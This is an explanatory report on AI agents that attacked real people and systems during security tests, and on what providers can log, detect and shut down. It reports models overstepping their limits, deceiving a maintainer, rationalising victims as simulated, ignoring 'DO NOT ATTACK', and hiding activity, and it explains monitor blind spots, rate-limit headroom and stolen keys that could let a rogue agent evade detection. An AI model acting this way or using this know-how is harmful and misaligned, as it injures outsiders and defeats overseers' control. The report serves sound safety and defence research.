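### Telling the model that its target was real

Mythos 5 referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as though the test's designers had invented them. In a passage of its August report that Willison quotes, AISI was unsure how far the model recognised that they were real. UK AISI returned to the question in October with *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) and a longer technical study by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026).

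The researchers condensed the agent's history into a summary, as a scaffold does when the history gets too long. The summary ended just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "sim", then added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real. Mythos 5 continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns. Another AI made up the replies from websites, so nothing reached the real internet. In separate trials, the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly whether an attack would harm a real person.

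After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm somebody, but it attacked anyway. With all 16 clarifications in place, it continued the attack in all 25 trials. When the researchers added a section telling it "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25.

With so few trials, 3 in 25 is compatible with a true rate between about 3% and 31%. Still, the direct order prevented most of the attacks, while information about the victim prevented none. An explicit prohibition would give an operator a good deal of protection, but not enough to rely on. The order may work better in the operator's main instructions, where a customer would normally put it, than in a summary of earlier work.

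The trials began in the middle of an attack, so they measured whether a model would stop rather than whether it would start. XenoSpectrum's account of the October reports describes a similar pattern, in which models attacked less often when they recognised the harm early but almost never stopped once they had begun.

Järviniemi and colleagues ran 225 of these trials on each of ten models. The models continued attacking or preparing to attack in 42% of the trials, though Claude Opus 5.5 never did. But the other models were continuing a plan that Mythos 5 had made, and some of them might never have started one themselves.

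### Bad arguments for a convenient conclusion

When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave reasons that didn't support its answer. The project contained a CLAUDE.md file, which holds instructions for Claude when it helps with the code. Mythos 5 took this as a sign that the maintainer was an AI planted by the test's designers, although many human developers use such a file. It also treated the date, 2026, as evidence that the world was fake, although Anthropic released the model in June of that year. Some of its arguments were circular. For example, it argued that the designers must control the maintainer because otherwise the attack wouldn't be a legitimate solution.

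Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning, because that conclusion would have let the model finish its task. Mythos 5 also made more of these arguments than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

The one-sidedness is good evidence of bias, but probably slightly weaker than it seems. The researchers knew that the maintainer was real, and people notice bad arguments more easily when they know the conclusion is wrong. This problem doesn't affect the trials in which Mythos 5 attacked while admitting the harm, because nobody has to judge its arguments there.

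### Anthropic's four cases

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) begins with a search of about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. The search found three cases of Claude getting into real systems without authorisation, which Anthropic disclosed on July 30. In August the company found a fourth case in transcripts that the search had missed.

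Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to hacking. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four cases, but no others as severe. Claude may miss things when reviewing transcripts from other Claude models. METR has agreed to investigate the cases independently.

The same outside partner had built all the tests involved. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems Claude could attack. AISI deliberately allowed internet access in its test. In both organisations' tests, the models ran without their usual cyber safeguards.

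| Model | What it did | How it treated its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package, then got into a security company's database | Kept calling the internet a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was real |
| An internal research model | Broke into outsiders' accounts | Checked whether the internet was real, wrongly decided it was a copy, and stopped on discovering the mistake |
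| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded a real company's user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic hasn't yet studied this in depth |

The Mythos 5 case involved PyPI, the public store from which most Python software comes. The model needed a phone number to register an email address. To buy one, it tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency. That failed, but it eventually registered another way and published three versions of its package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and one of them leaked the login that the model used to get into the security company's database.

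GitHub and PyPI don't seem to have required the kind of identity check that the models failed in RepliBench, so an agent that can't pay for a phone number may still be able to open an account.

Opus 4.7 made a simpler mistake in four separate runs. It took the real company for the fictional target because they shared a name and the company was reachable from the test machine.

### What Claude believed

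In July, Anthropic described its first three cases as closer to operational failures. It thought Claude had attacked real systems because Claude believed they were simulated. By September, the company had changed its mind and said it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements.

Anthropic showed individual results from the PyPI incident to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the rest of the history. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the results came from real systems, so the evidence was clear enough for the model to interpret correctly when it wasn't in the middle of the task.

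Anthropic also replayed the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged the possible harm more often but attacked about as much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Several times during the original run, it had noted that its next step would work whether the world was real or simulated, so its belief about which was true may not have made much difference to what it did.

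The other models behaved differently. Hints that nobody had authorised the attack made Opus 4.7 much less likely to proceed. The internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it realised its mistake, but it continued in most reruns, so it may have stopped the first time only by luck.

Anthropic found no sign in any of the four cases that Claude was coordinating with other agents or hiding what it had done. Agents did both in AISI's incident, where one left accounts for others and the one behind the GitHub attack disguised its earlier posts. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic still rated the GitHub attack as about as serious as the PyPI case, and as a slightly smaller departure from the task because Mythos 5 had tried the permitted methods first.

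### Rates of 0.3% and 30% for the same model

Both organisations also built simulated tests to measure how common the behavior was. AISI gave eight models 100 invented hacking challenges, each with a specified target and a summary of attempts that had already failed. It counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Anthropic used a challenge that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope, and counted severely harmful actions.

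| Model | AISI's 100 scenarios | Anthropic's challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | about 80% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | about 30% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | about 30% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | – |

Mythos 5 has the highest rate in both columns. But Mythos 5.1 attacked in one of 300 trials in AISI's test and nearly a third of the time in Anthropic's. Much of this difference may be because Anthropic's challenge had no permitted solution, though the two tests also counted different things. A model's attack rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the task.

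Some of the low rates are less reassuring than others. When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 held back in AISI's scenarios, they mostly cited practical obstacles. The other models mostly reasoned that the attack was harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5's score of zero may therefore partly reflect a lack of skill. Opus 4.8's rate may also be too low, because the model ran out of context in 153 of its 200 trials.

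GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its trials that the results it was getting were fabricated. It may have attacked because it thought nobody could be hurt, so its 32% figure is hard to interpret. The newer Claude models, by contrast, often suspected that their conduct was being tested and may have behaved well for that reason. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of trials.

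AISI therefore can't say whether Anthropic's newer models are better behaved or just better at recognising tests. Anthropic gives more credit to training. In its experiments, more training on good conduct reduced biased reasoning on a test it had kept separate from training. This is evidence that training helps, but it concerns how the models reason and doesn't rule out AISI's explanation for the fall in attacks.

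### Did the agents only do as they were told?

Critics including the computer scientist Vishal Misra and the technology site Techdirt argue that such agents should not be called "rogue" because they only followed instructions in badly secured tests.

Several facts support this. All of these agents had been told to hack something. UK AISI accepts that its design choices partly enabled the behavior, and it hadn't told the models to stay off the internet or to avoid deceiving people. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, which gave Claude some reason to treat anything it could reach as part of the exercise. The Record describes the agent in AISI's test as acting "all without human instruction", which is true of the deception but not of the hacking.

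The objection fits Opus 4.7 best, because the model attacked what it took to be its assigned target and became much more cautious when it saw signs that it lacked permission.

The explanation that the agent was only following instructions does not fit Mythos 5 well. In some prompts, AISI mistakenly declared the network needed for the intended solution off-limits. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden network anyway in 7 of 10 such runs. An agent that only followed instructions would have reported that it couldn't finish.

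AISI found that in some runs the agent took unsanctioned action even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge as intended. Impossible tasks may still encourage such action, since the agents in OpenAI's ExploitGym test went furthest on tasks they couldn't solve. The incident summary doesn't give the number of runs in which the agent took unsanctioned action despite having the needed instructions, so it isn't possible to tell how much the faulty prompts raised the rate.

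The replays are stronger evidence against the objection. If Mythos 5 had simply misunderstood who its target was, 16 clarifications should have stopped it at least sometimes. The few attacks that followed "DO NOT ATTACK" went against an explicit order. The replays were simulations, and the rest of the summary still described a half-finished attack. The model therefore had contradictory information, but that was a reason to check with somebody, or at least to wait.

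In the same 100 AISI scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code 60% of the time and Opus 5 tried 1% of the time. Both models had the same instructions, so the instructions can't explain the gap. Opus 5's suspicion that it was in a test might explain part of it, but that suspicion is also a difference between the models.

The critics have a stronger argument about prevention. Anthropic believes that none of its four cases would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. But most customers can't use this remedy, because an assistant such as OpenClaw needs the internet to read email and use websites.

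The dispute over the word "rogue" depends on its definition. If it means having aims of one's own, the critics are probably right, because Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task and AISI thinks its agent was trying to solve the challenge. If it only means acting without authorisation, Mythos 5 qualifies, because AISI had authorised attacks on a simulated network and the agent deceived a stranger on GitHub instead.

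### How often would it happen with safeguards on?

These incidents show that commercial models can deceive and attack outsiders without being asked, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens. The three cases in Anthropic's first search involved six of about 141,000 runs, or one in 23,500. In AISI's test, it happened in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, a rate nearly five thousand times as high.

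Neither rate is a good estimate of the rate for customers. Many of Anthropic's 141,000 transcripts may have had no working internet connection, and Anthropic counted only actual access to other people's systems, whereas AISI also counted failed attempts. AISI's challenge was hard and sometimes misconfigured. The cyber classifiers were off in all of these runs.

Anthropic ran its safeguards on the recorded transcripts to estimate what they would have blocked. The classifiers in Claude Fable 5, its generally available model, would have blocked all three cases that Anthropic studied in depth. The filter that checks autonomous actions in Claude Code, its coding tool, would have blocked two of the three.

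This is encouraging, but there were only three cases, and a filter that catches only half of such attacks would catch all three one time in eight. A recorded transcript also can't show what the agent would have tried after the filter blocked it. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 kept going after people had refused its code.

Some customers also use a model without these classifiers. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* says Mythos 5 lacks the ones built into Fable 5, though Anthropic offers it only by invitation, for defensive security work. AISI says the exact configurations it tested aren't commercially available.

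It is also unclear how often a customer's agent would mistake real people for simulated ones. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a figure from OpenAI, whose models showed signs of thinking they were in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal use. Most of those cases were presumably harmless, because few ordinary tasks involve attacking anybody, but they show that the mistake isn't confined to hacking tests.

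Tests will probably produce fewer such incidents. AISI has tightened its limits on internet access, and Anthropic paused some outside security tests and kept a new model out of the UK's pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Researchers will therefore depend more on simulations, which the newest models often recognise.

AISI saw no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. MJ Rathbun's attack on a matplotlib maintainer is the closest example from ordinary use, but it was much milder and involved no malicious code. Nobody outside the providers knows how many comparable agents were running at the time without attacking anyone. To calculate how often such attacks happen, a provider would have to count both the attacks and the uneventful runs in its own records.

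## What providers can see: logs, automated review and time to detection

Most of those records last about a month. After that, the provider has little beyond account details, billing records and whatever its filters flagged. If nobody suspects an agent for six weeks, the record of how it first went wrong may be gone.

### What a request leaves behind

By default, OpenAI logs almost everything that passes through its API. These *abuse monitoring logs* may include the customer's prompts, the model's responses and the results of OpenAI's classifiers. OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to protect its services or other people.

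Anthropic deletes ordinary API inputs and outputs within 30 days, according to its page *How long do you store my organization's data?*. If a classifier flags a conversation as breaking the rules, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. *API and data retention*, in Anthropic's developer documentation, instead says that by default the company doesn't retain conversation content for most models. Both pages give the same rule for the strongest models. Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has kept all prompts and outputs from its Mythos-class models, which include Fable 5, for 30 days, according to *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026).

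A provider can learn a lot from an agent's log, because the scaffold sends the identity files and the history so far with each request. Unlike a human fraudster, a hosted agent can't act on a plan unless the plan, or enough text to reconstruct it, passes through the provider's servers. A single request from late in a task may contain nearly the whole task, so a filter that checks one request and then discards it can still catch an agent halfway through a long fraud. But the filter can't connect that fraud to one from last week, or to a copy of the agent on another account.

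### What the log leaves out

The provider can see the commands that the model requests and whatever results the scaffold sends back, but not the operator's machine itself. If a model writes a program that sends a thousand emails, the provider sees the program but not the emails.

An operator may also use several providers, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, which leaves each company with only part of the record. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes a researcher in China who used Claude to build software for attacking air defences while running another model on an internal network. Anthropic could see only the work done with Claude.

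Customers can also buy Claude through Amazon Bedrock or a version that Google manages, where the cloud company handles the data. The 30-day rule for the strongest models still applies, but the logs stay with Amazon or Google. An Anthropic investigator following an agent from Anthropic's own API to Bedrock would presumably need Amazon's help.

Some customers have *zero-retention* contracts, under which the provider doesn't store their prompts or responses after answering. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers for these customers and may keep the text of flagged sessions. Both companies have to approve these contracts, so a hobbyist with a runaway assistant is unlikely to have one, though a bank might.

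Until recently, OpenAI's safety checks for these customers looked at each interaction separately. In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) announced Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related interactions while the text stays in storage that the customer controls. It is meant to catch, among other risks, an agent that keeps acting after being told to stop. OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's insistence on keeping logs, but Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* has since described a similar system that sends its alerts straight to the customer, without needing Anthropic's staff to review them.

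| How the customer gets the model | What remains afterwards | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API, default terms | Prompts, responses and classifier results for up to 30 days | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's API, zero retention with Private Safety Processing | Text for automated review | Customer; OpenAI gets the category and severity of alerts |
| Anthropic's API, Mythos-class model | Prompts and outputs for 30 days | Anthropic |
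| Amazon Bedrock or Google's Agent Platform, Mythos-class model | Prompts and outputs for 30 days | The cloud company |
| Anthropic's API, older zero-retention contract | Classifier results and flagged sessions | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Text for automated review | Customer, if it chooses its own storage |

Sending alerts to the customer should work well for a bank whose agent has gone rogue, because the bank wants to know and can inspect its own machines. Alerts would be useless against an operator who wants the agent to be rogue. OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from a customer to investigate a severe risk, but it promises to notify the customer in writing first, which would warn a malicious operator.

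### From millions of conversations to a few

Nobody could read all of this, so automated filters do most of the reviewing. In Anthropic's search after the summer's security incidents, the first scan ruled out about 98% of the transcripts.

Anthropic's everyday review of its strongest models is similar. By default, none of its staff can open a stored conversation. If the automated systems flag one, a small group of approved reviewers may read it, and each reading goes into a log that they can't alter. Other systems compare requests over days or weeks, because a campaign of espionage or extortion may consist of requests that each look harmless.

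Investigators also start from a lead, such as a suspicious account or a tip, and look for related activity. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for hacking-related misuse, which it had found through automated safeguards and investigations.

If the first filter misses a conversation and no investigator has another reason to look, nobody reads the text before it is deleted. In one Iranian case in the September report, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards did worse on requests that seemed innocent individually. Most of a rogue agent's actions could also seem innocent individually.

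### One rogue agent in 100,000

Ordinary agents also wake on a timer, rent servers, open accounts, email strangers and rewrite their own memory files, and developers routinely start copies of their agents. A rogue agent does these things without authorisation, but the text the provider sees often doesn't show whether an action was authorised. For example, the provider may see an agent set up a second server without knowing whether the operator asked for it in person, approved it afterwards or doesn't know it exists.

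The identity files provide some evidence, since they usually contain the operator's instructions, but an agent can edit them. Weeks without a human message might suggest that the operator has gone, though many people set up an agent so that they don't have to write to it.

Because rogue agents are presumably rare, even a very good detector would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that one account in 100,000 belongs to a rogue agent, and that a detector is 99% accurate both ways: it flags 99% of rogue agents and clears 99% of innocent ones. Among 100,000 accounts, it will probably flag the rogue one, but it will also flag 1% of the other 99,999, or about 1,000 innocent accounts. The chance that a flagged account is really rogue is

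(0.00001 × 0.99) / (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.001

or about one in a thousand. If a reviewer needs 15 minutes for each account, finding the one rogue agent takes about 250 hours.

A provider can improve these odds by adding more checks or by using a stricter detector:

| Method | Innocent accounts flagged | Chance of catching the rogue agent | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
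| One check, 99% accurate both ways | 1,000 | 99% | 0.1% |
| Two independent checks | 10 | 98% | 9% |
| Three independent checks | 0.1 | 97% | 91% |
| One strict check that flags 1 innocent account in 10,000 | 10 | 50% | 5% |

Three checks look excellent in the table only because the calculation assumes that their mistakes are unrelated. Three classifiers that read the same text would tend to misjudge the same accounts. A check that uses different information, such as a complaint from a hosting company or a report of a stolen card, would help much more.

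The cheapest extra check might be to email the operator. A thousand automatic emails cost almost nothing, and an innocent operator can confirm in a few seconds that the agent is theirs. That would leave the operators who didn't reply and any who lied. Those who didn't reply would include many people who ignore emails from software companies, but also operators who have neglected their agents, and neglected agents are the hardest to find in other ways.

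The rate of one in 100,000 is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. At one in 1,000, a single check would flag only about ten innocent accounts for each rogue one. A rogue agent that writes malware is also much easier to identify than one that sells mugs to pay for its inference.

### How long the known operations lasted

Published threat reports give some idea of how quickly providers catch serious misuse. In the best-known case, Chinese state-sponsored attackers used Claude in an espionage campaign against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* dates the detection to mid-September 2025, about two months before the company made the campaign public in November.

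Anthropic's September 2026 report seldom gives the date an operation began. But it covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, so other dates in the report can set limits on how long some of them lasted.

| Operation | How long it used Claude | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|
| Activist hacking European political groups | About a month | Not stated |
| Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group | About three weeks on one stolen key | Not stated |
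| About 70 fake news sites run from France | Probably more than 11 weeks | An investigation into influence operations in the region |
| Writers for Russian state media | Probably at least nine weeks | Anthropic's own detection systems |
| Software for a Russian drone swarm | At most about 15 weeks | An internal investigation into weapons work |
| Propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic | Unknown | A tip from outside investigators |
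| Fake grassroots posts in Kenya | Unknown | A tip from OpenAI |

Where the dates allow an estimate, detection seems to have taken weeks or months, which is far too slow to prevent a break-in. The ShinyHunters criminals went from one stolen login to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, and the activist got inside at least 14 of 42 targets in a month. At the rates in the earlier growth example, 100 copies of an agent would become about 450 in a month.

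Stolen keys make detection harder because the activity appears to belong to the key's owner. The activist ran the whole campaign on other people's keys. A rogue agent with a stolen key would have the same advantage, at least until the owner noticed unexpected charges.

Two of the operations came to light through tips, which suggests that outsiders fill some of the gaps in a provider's own records. The Kenyan case is especially relevant to an agent that changes providers, because OpenAI noticed somebody returning after a ban and told Anthropic, which then found the same sort of work on Claude.

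Some operators were also careless. Three Iranian propaganda accounts repeatedly named their institutions and their own jobs to Claude. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts, but the software behind them always requested 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image prompts. Anthropic has since built detectors based on that operation's habits. A provider might recognise copies of a rogue agent in a similar way, because each would send nearly the same identity files with every request. But many legitimate agents start from the same OpenClaw templates, so the provider would have to look at the parts of the files that differ from the template.

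In all of these operations, people chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Anthropic found that AI was doing more and more of the work; in one example, a fleet of 13 agents collected documents on a schedule with nobody supervising. Because people directed these operations, the cases are better evidence of how well a provider detects malicious customers than of how well it would detect an agent acting against its operator's wishes.

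The published cases also exclude any operation the provider missed, and Anthropic chose them because they were notable or new. If a provider caught half of all operations within a month and never found the other half, its reports would make it look as if it caught every operation within a month.

### Agents inside four AI companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report, from May 2026, offers a different kind of evidence because METR could ask what the monitors would miss. It covers agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between February 16 and March 16. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored them. METR then assessed whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running autonomously without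 human knowledge or permission.

METR concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that AI agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment. It also concluded that they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish them or appear to have finished them. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power.

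The companies' monitors have caught many cases of harmful behavior, though the monitors vary in quality. BestHub's *Can AI Go Rogue?*, a secondhand summary, reports that OpenAI said less than 0.1% of its agents' traffic evaded its automated monitors, and that Anthropic's monitors caught over 80% of misbehavior in artificial scenarios. The two figures probably measure different things. A company can't count misbehavior that its monitors checked but failed to recognise, so OpenAI's figure may only describe how much traffic was never checked. Anthropic's figure is more informative because the testers knew what misbehavior the scenarios contained.

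If the monitors had an independent 80% chance of catching each harmful action, an agent would get through five such actions undetected only once in about 3,000 tries. But the chances may not be independent, because a blind spot that hides one action may also hide the next four. METR's testers found weaknesses in the monitoring, but David Rein, who spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model, estimated that a real one would be caught within days or at most weeks (80,000 Hours, *Landmark new METR report*, 2026). It would have to take many actions to achieve anything serious, and each would be another chance to catch it.

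Rein also had the advantage, which a model wouldn't, that nobody was monitoring his notes. METR believes that the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they could have read his notes. The models of that time needed to reason in writing to solve hard problems, so a monitor could read the equivalent of Rein's notes. The models were also poor strategists. In METR's test, Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at distinguishing 16 effective plans for getting past the monitors from 16 ineffective ones.

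The companies could remove confidential details from what METR published or withdraw without any public notice, and METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solid nor important to the conclusions. The findings are also nine months old, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months. The Hugging Face incident that July fits both parts of METR's conclusion fairly well, since OpenAI took days to notice the agents but closed their runs within a week of starting to investigate.

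A customer's agent starts with much less access than these internal agents had, but it would be harder to investigate. An AI company can check an internal agent's transcripts against the command history of its machine, the cloud records and the bills for discrepancies. With a customer's agent, the model provider has the transcripts and its own bills, the hosting company has the server records, and the operator has the command history. The provider can't demand the records held by the other two, and the operator may not know that anything is wrong.

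## What providers can stop: bans, rate limits and switching a model off

A provider that suspects an agent has gone rogue can block one request, slow the whole account, close it, or change the model for everybody. The stronger measures stop more agents but affect more customers who have done nothing wrong.

### Blocking one request

A classifier can block a request before the model answers it, or block the answer before the scaffold receives it. The account stays open, so the agent can try something else in the next round.

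A mistaken block is a small nuisance for a person chatting with a model, but it matters more for agents because they make so many requests. If a classifier wrongly blocks one request in 1,000, it will interrupt about 10% of legitimate tasks that take 100 requests. If it wrongly blocks one in 100, it will interrupt 63% of them.

Anthropic replayed its own incidents and found that the classifiers would have stopped all three attacks, which is encouraging for stopping obvious hacking. Requests with an innocent explanation are harder to filter. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a China-linked attacker who asked Google's Gemini model for help with a compromised system. Gemini refused at first but helped after the attacker gave a false reason for asking. Google notes that the same prompts would be harmless from someone who really had that reason, so a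 filter strict enough to stop the attacker would also have blocked honest users.

iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* criticises Google for disabling accounts after detecting misuse instead of blocking it in real time, which gives attackers a chance to get something useful first. That is slightly unfair, since Google lists classifiers and protections inside the model among its measures, and Gemini did refuse some of these requests. But the refusals didn't end the attacks, and Google still had to close the accounts.

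### How many agents fit in one account

A rate limit only counts requests and tokens, so it doesn't depend on judging what a request is for. The number of agents that one account can run at once is

agents = tokens allowed per minute / tokens one agent uses per minute

As of December 1, 2026, a customer on Start, Anthropic's lowest standard tier, can send up to 2 million input tokens a minute to the Opus 4 models combined and spend up to $500 a month, according to the company's *Rate limits*.

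The number of tokens an agent uses depends on what it is doing. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, an agent that sends its whole conversation history uses about 100,000 tokens each time it wakes, and one that starts a fresh session uses 2,000 to 5,000. As a guide to a busy agent's use, *How to Track Claude Code Usage, Costs, and Token Limits* reports that Anthropic advises small teams to allow 200,000 to 300,000 tokens a minute for each person using its coding agent.

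The table uses 5,000 tokens for the fresh session and 250,000 a minute for the busy agent. The last column counts only input tokens, at Opus 4.6's price of $5 per million.

| Agent | Input tokens per minute | Agents the rate limit allows | What $500 a month pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wakes every half hour in a fresh session | 167 | 12,000 | 13 agents |
| Wakes every half hour with its whole history | 3,333 | 600 | One agent for three weeks |
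| Works flat out | 250,000 | 8 | One agent for about seven hours |

The first row assumes short identity files. OpenClaw's *Token use and costs* gives a default cap of 60,000 characters for these files, or about 15,000 tokens. An agent that sent the full 15,000 tokens on top of the 5,000 would use four times as many tokens, so the account could run 3,000 such agents instead of 12,000.

The spending cap is much stricter than the rate limit in every row, but it is much looser for big customers. The Scale tier's token allowance is five times Start's, while its monthly cap is $200,000, which is 400 times Start's and would pay for 277 agents that wake with their whole history. The largest customers negotiate their limits and have no monthly cap. A rogue agent on a large company's account can therefore use far more tokens before reaching a limit than one on a hobbyist's account.

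Anthropic also doesn't count repeated text toward the rate limit if its servers have recently processed and stored it, so a customer whose input is 80% repeated could send 10 million tokens a minute under a limit of 2 million. But the API stores that text for only five minutes by default, so an agent that runs every half hour normally gets no benefit.

The figure for the busy agent also allows for peak use, which few agents would keep up all day. Anthropic reports that its coding agent costs companies an average of about $13 per developer per active day. At that rate, an agent working every day would cost about $390 a month, which is under the Start cap.

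### Limits on a swarm and on a patient agent

These limits would seriously hinder a large, fast attack. About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face break-in. If each had used 250,000 tokens a minute, together they would have needed 175 million tokens a minute, the full allowance of 18 Scale accounts. OpenAI was running those agents itself, so no customer's limit applied to them.

Anthropic also has *ramp limits*, which restrict how quickly an account's use can rise from one minute to the next. They would slow a swarm that started all at once, but not copies that appear every ten days, as in the earlier growth example.

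A rate limit also does almost nothing to stop a single agent that works slowly. The agent in the first row of the table uses less than 0.01% of the account's allowance, but it could send a few fraudulent emails a day for about $36 a month in input tokens. Anthropic's example plan for a company with 200 developers allows each developer 20,000 tokens a minute, about 120 times what this agent uses. A limit low enough to stop the agent would make the service useless to ordinary customers.

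Even fairly ambitious misuse can stay within rate limits. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a North Korean group that sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse software flaws. Anthropic's Start tier allows 1,000 requests a minute to the Opus 4 models, so a customer could send several thousand in a few minutes.

These limits also interrupt honest customers. An account that reaches its monthly cap stops working until the first of the next month, unless Anthropic raises the cap sooner. New customers may start with lower limits than the published ones, which Anthropic says is partly to prevent fraud. The lower starting limits inconvenience new businesses, but they should be the most useful limits against an agent that opens its own accounts. An operator can also set a lower spending limit, which still applies after the operator stops watching.

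### Malware with a key inside

Closing an account stops every agent that uses it. Some recent malware provides a real-world test of this, because it needs an API key to send requests to a hosted model while it runs.

In *LABScon25 Replay*, Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro describe how SentinelLABS searched for LLM-enabled malware on VirusTotal, a service that collects suspicious files. Much of this malware has its API key and prompts written into the code, so researchers can search for both. They found over 7,000 files containing more than 6,000 different keys. Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* reports that most were harmless programs that had leaked a key by accident, but that the search also uncovered previously unknown malware. It adds that this kind of malware is fragile because a provider can revoke its keys.

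The effect of revoking a key depends on what the malware uses the model for. One version of PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program that Google found in 2025, used Gemini to rewrite its code every hour so that antivirus software wouldn't recognise it. Without a key, this version can't rewrite itself, but copies already on people's machines can still run the code they have. Google Threat Intelligence Group disabled the accounts and other resources behind PROMPTFLUX. This is weak evidence of what bans can do against a working attack, because the program was unfinished and couldn't yet break into anything.

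Losing access to its model would do more damage to PROMPTSTEAL, malware that a Russian state-backed group used against Ukraine. Google says this was the first time it had seen malware query a language model in a live operation. PROMPTSTEAL used a model to write the commands for finding and copying documents, then ran them, so without the model it would have no commands to run. But Google couldn't have revoked its key, because the malware used Qwen, an open-weight model, through Hugging Face's service, probably with stolen access.

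A ban can also stop malware that uses a provider's service in some other way. Microsoft's *SesameOp novel backdoor uses OpenAI Assistants API for command and control* (2025) reports that attackers controlled the SesameOp malware through one of OpenAI's services. After Microsoft shared its findings, OpenAI disabled an API key and an account that it believed the attackers had used.

By 2026, some malware developers had prepared for their keys being revoked. PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program, uses Gemini to work out where to tap on the victim's screen. If Google revokes its Gemini key, its operators can get it working again by sending it a new one remotely. Google Threat Intelligence Group took this as a sign that the developers had expected defenders to cut it off.

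A ban should therefore work well against an agent that has one key and nobody to give it another. Like PROMPTSPY, an agent with a helpful operator can start again as soon as the operator has another account.

### Twenty-four thousand accounts

Opening new accounts can be a business. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using Claude's answers to train their own models without permission. Together they had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through companies that resell it. One reseller ran a network of more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and replaced accounts when Anthropic banned them.

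Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, which is as many requests as an idle agent that wakes 48 times a day would make in two weeks. Usage varied widely, since Moonshot had 3.4 million exchanges through only hundreds of accounts, an average of at least 3,400 each. But many accounts must have made few enough requests to stay well within an ordinary rate limit. Rate limits apply to each customer separately, so they can't restrain someone who can keep opening accounts.

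The size of such a network depends on two things:

accounts running at once = accounts opened per day × average days before a ban

Anthropic doesn't say how long the accounts lasted. If they lasted 30 days on average, keeping a network of 20,000 accounts the same size would have required about 670 new accounts a day. If Anthropic had banned each account after three days, it would have required about 6,700. A provider can therefore shrink a network by finding and banning accounts sooner or by making new ones harder to open.

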